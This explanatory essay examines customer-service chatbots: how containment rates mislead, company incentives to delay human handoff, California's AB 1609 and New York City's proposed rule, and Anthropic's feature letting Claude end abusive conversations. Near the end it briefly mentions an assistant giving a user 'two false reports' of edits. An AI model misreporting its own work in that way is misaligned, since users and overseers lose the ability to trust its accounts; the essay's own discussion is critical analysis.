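Many companies judge a chatbot by its containment rate, the share of conversations that never reach an employee. As Brinsa points out, a customer who gets a useless answer and closes the window raises this rate as much as one whose problem the chatbot solves.

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000 customer conversations. It solves the problem in 600 and transfers 250 to staff, and the other 150 customers give up. Its containment rate, the share of conversations not transferred to staff, is 75%, although it solved only 60% of the problems. Now suppose the company hides the transfer option behind another menu, and 50 of the 250 customers give up instead of reaching a person. Containment rises to 80%, while the share of problems the chatbot solves stays at 60%.

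The earlier cost calculation also changes if a company counts only its own spending and ignores the customer's time. If an automated attempt costs the company 10 cents and an employee costs $6, another attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 0.10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7%.

The incentive to delay a transfer is stronger if some customers leave. Suppose 30% of them give up after another failure. An attempt that is certain to fail then costs the company $0.10 + 0.7 × $6 = $4.30 on average, which is $1.70 less than the $6 cost of an immediate transfer. A company that tracks lost business would weigh that loss against the saving, but the team that runs the chatbot may be responsible only for the support budget.

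New York City has proposed a rule that would make companies collect better numbers. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, they would have to count the interactions resolved without a transfer and those with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would include the customer with the missing refund if she came back the next day, but not if she waited a week or accepted the loss. It would also include people who returned about something unrelated.

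The logs that the city wants would also show which customers reached a person and which only joined a queue or received an alternative, such as an email address. They wouldn't show whether anyone then fixed the problem. For the double charge, the company could check whether the customer got the money back.

### The case for automation

An automated answer is often better than a long wait for a person. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that these tools can handle many routine questions quickly, cheaply and at any hour, which reduces average response times. It also warns of "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated responses.

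Automation can help even the customers who need a person, by keeping the queue short. Suppose a team can deal with 60 customers an hour, and after a power cut 90 an hour get in touch. The queue grows by 30 an hour, so a new customer waits 15 minutes after the first half hour and an hour after two hours. If a chatbot resolves a third of the cases, only 60 customers an hour reach the team and the queue stops growing. This works only if the chatbot really resolves those cases, because customers it merely puts off will join the queue later, probably in a worse mood.

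It is harder to say how many cases current chatbots resolve, because containment rates don't measure this. The phone-support agents in the AC3 tests failed at least a fifth of the time, even with the full history. This is much worse than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested when he claimed that AI in customer support "does not make mistakes".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) states that "everybody hates" generative AI chatbots, but its evidence is too weak to support that claim. In one poll it cites, 70% of Americans found automated phone systems frustrating compared with live staff, though those systems include older menu systems as well as chatbots.

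The committee also cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 28% of that group, or about 23% of everyone surveyed, would wait more than five minutes, and 16% of the group would wait at least eleven. On these figures, a chatbot that solves the problem in two minutes would suit many people better than a ten-minute queue. But the question was about a first contact, and someone whose corrections have already failed twice may be willing to wait longer.

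### Laws on reaching a person

California has passed a law on reaching a person, and New York City has proposed a rule. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) gives the text of the California law. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports the scope and fines of the city's proposal, and Brinsa describes how it would work.

| | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|
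| Status | Signed 28 September 2026 | Proposed 20 October 2026, with a hearing set for 19 November |
| Businesses | More than $500 million in annual revenue, with exemptions | Any that do business in the city |
| Access to a person | Within 15 minutes of a request, or an appointment within one business day | A single step, such as "Press 0", into a queue with an estimated wait, or an alternative if staff are unavailable |
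| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each further violation | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 for each further violation |

California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). It applies when a customer asks for a person through any commonly understood command or menu choice. Once an employee answers, the company must also try to keep each further hold under 15 minutes and the total under an hour.

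California's requirements are weaker than the time limits suggest. A company only has to make a "good faith effort", which it can do by adopting commercially reasonable standards designed to comply. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. The law also doesn't require that the employee who answers be able to fix the problem. It excludes services that offer a free option, so it probably wouldn't apply to support for a chat assistant with a free tier.

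New York's proposal comes closer to addressing the loop itself. As Brinsa explains, it would treat a company as deceptive if it promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that didn't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong answers. So a customer could have a grievance even if she never asked for a person. The phrase "repeatedly and unreasonably" doesn't specify how many failures would count.

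Under New York City's proposed rule, the city would presume that a company is in violation if it offers no way to reach a person, but the company could try to show otherwise. When no employee is free or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could instead offer one of seven alternatives, including a contact form, an email address or a callback with a stated timeframe. Even these might have helped one public commenter, who described yelling at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message, and asked only for a voicemail inbox.

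The mayor's administration calls the rule the first of its kind in the country, although California had signed its law three weeks earlier. The city's rule goes further by covering small businesses and the misdirection that comes before a request. Sundaram reports that the start date depends on how many comments the city receives, and that companies would then get a transition period.

Both measures also require companies to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. California's requires this whenever a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. Disclosure may reduce disappointment if it leads people to expect less. The experiments by Crolic and colleagues don't test this, because they varied how human the chatbot seemed, not whether customers were told it was a chatbot.

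Business groups objected to the Californian bill as it went through the legislature. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) warned of high compliance costs and possibly worse service. The industry group InternetWorks objected that the bill treated a free app, a paid subscription and an online marketplace alike. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an earlier draft that gave companies five minutes to connect a customer.

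The final version addresses some of these objections. In the power cut example, the company would have missed a five-minute limit within ten minutes of the surge, and a 15-minute limit within half an hour. The appointment option lets the company comply without hiring staff for its busiest hour, though it helps a customer with a billing error more than one who is locked out of her account at an airport.

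US President Biden criticised customer-service "doom loops" in 2024. In 2025, two senators proposed a bill that would require call-centre agents to disclose whether they were AI and to transfer customers to an American call centre on request. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in June 2026 that the federal efforts had so far been unsuccessful.

The European Union has a narrower rule for financial services sold at a distance. From 19 June 2026, Directive 2023/2673 requires member states to give consumers who use online tools such as chatbots a right to human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. A Spanish customer-service law from December 2025 goes further and bars large companies and providers of essential services from relying only on automated systems. It gives them a year to adapt.

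### Assistants that end the conversation

An assistant can also end the conversation without passing the user to anyone. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (August 2025) announced that those two models could do this in its consumer chat products, in extreme cases where a user is persistently harmful or abusive.

Anthropic developed Claude's ability to end conversations mainly as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI systems. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but takes the possibility seriously enough to look for precautions with little downside. Letting a model leave an abusive conversation is one such precaution, and may prevent some harm if the model has welfare. Anthropic also considers the feature somewhat relevant to alignment and safeguards.

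Claude is supposed to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic tells it not to do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can't add messages to a conversation that Claude has ended, but can start a new one immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The threshold seems to be high in practice. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that the model kept chatting when the reporter tried to trigger the feature.

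A handoff keeps the customer's request open and gives it to someone who may be able to meet it. Claude's feature for ending conversations closes the chat even if the user still wants something, and its main purpose is to protect the model. It would be a bad response to a frustration loop, because a user who types "JUST PUT IT BACK" after two false reports is angry but not abusive, and she still needs section 3 restored.

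A new chat might help the user because it would contain none of the failed drafts, but the assistant doesn't have to end the conversation for her to start one. She can open a new chat whenever she likes, and an assistant that has run out of ideas can suggest it. If it also lists the edits that worked, she won't have to reconstruct them from memory.
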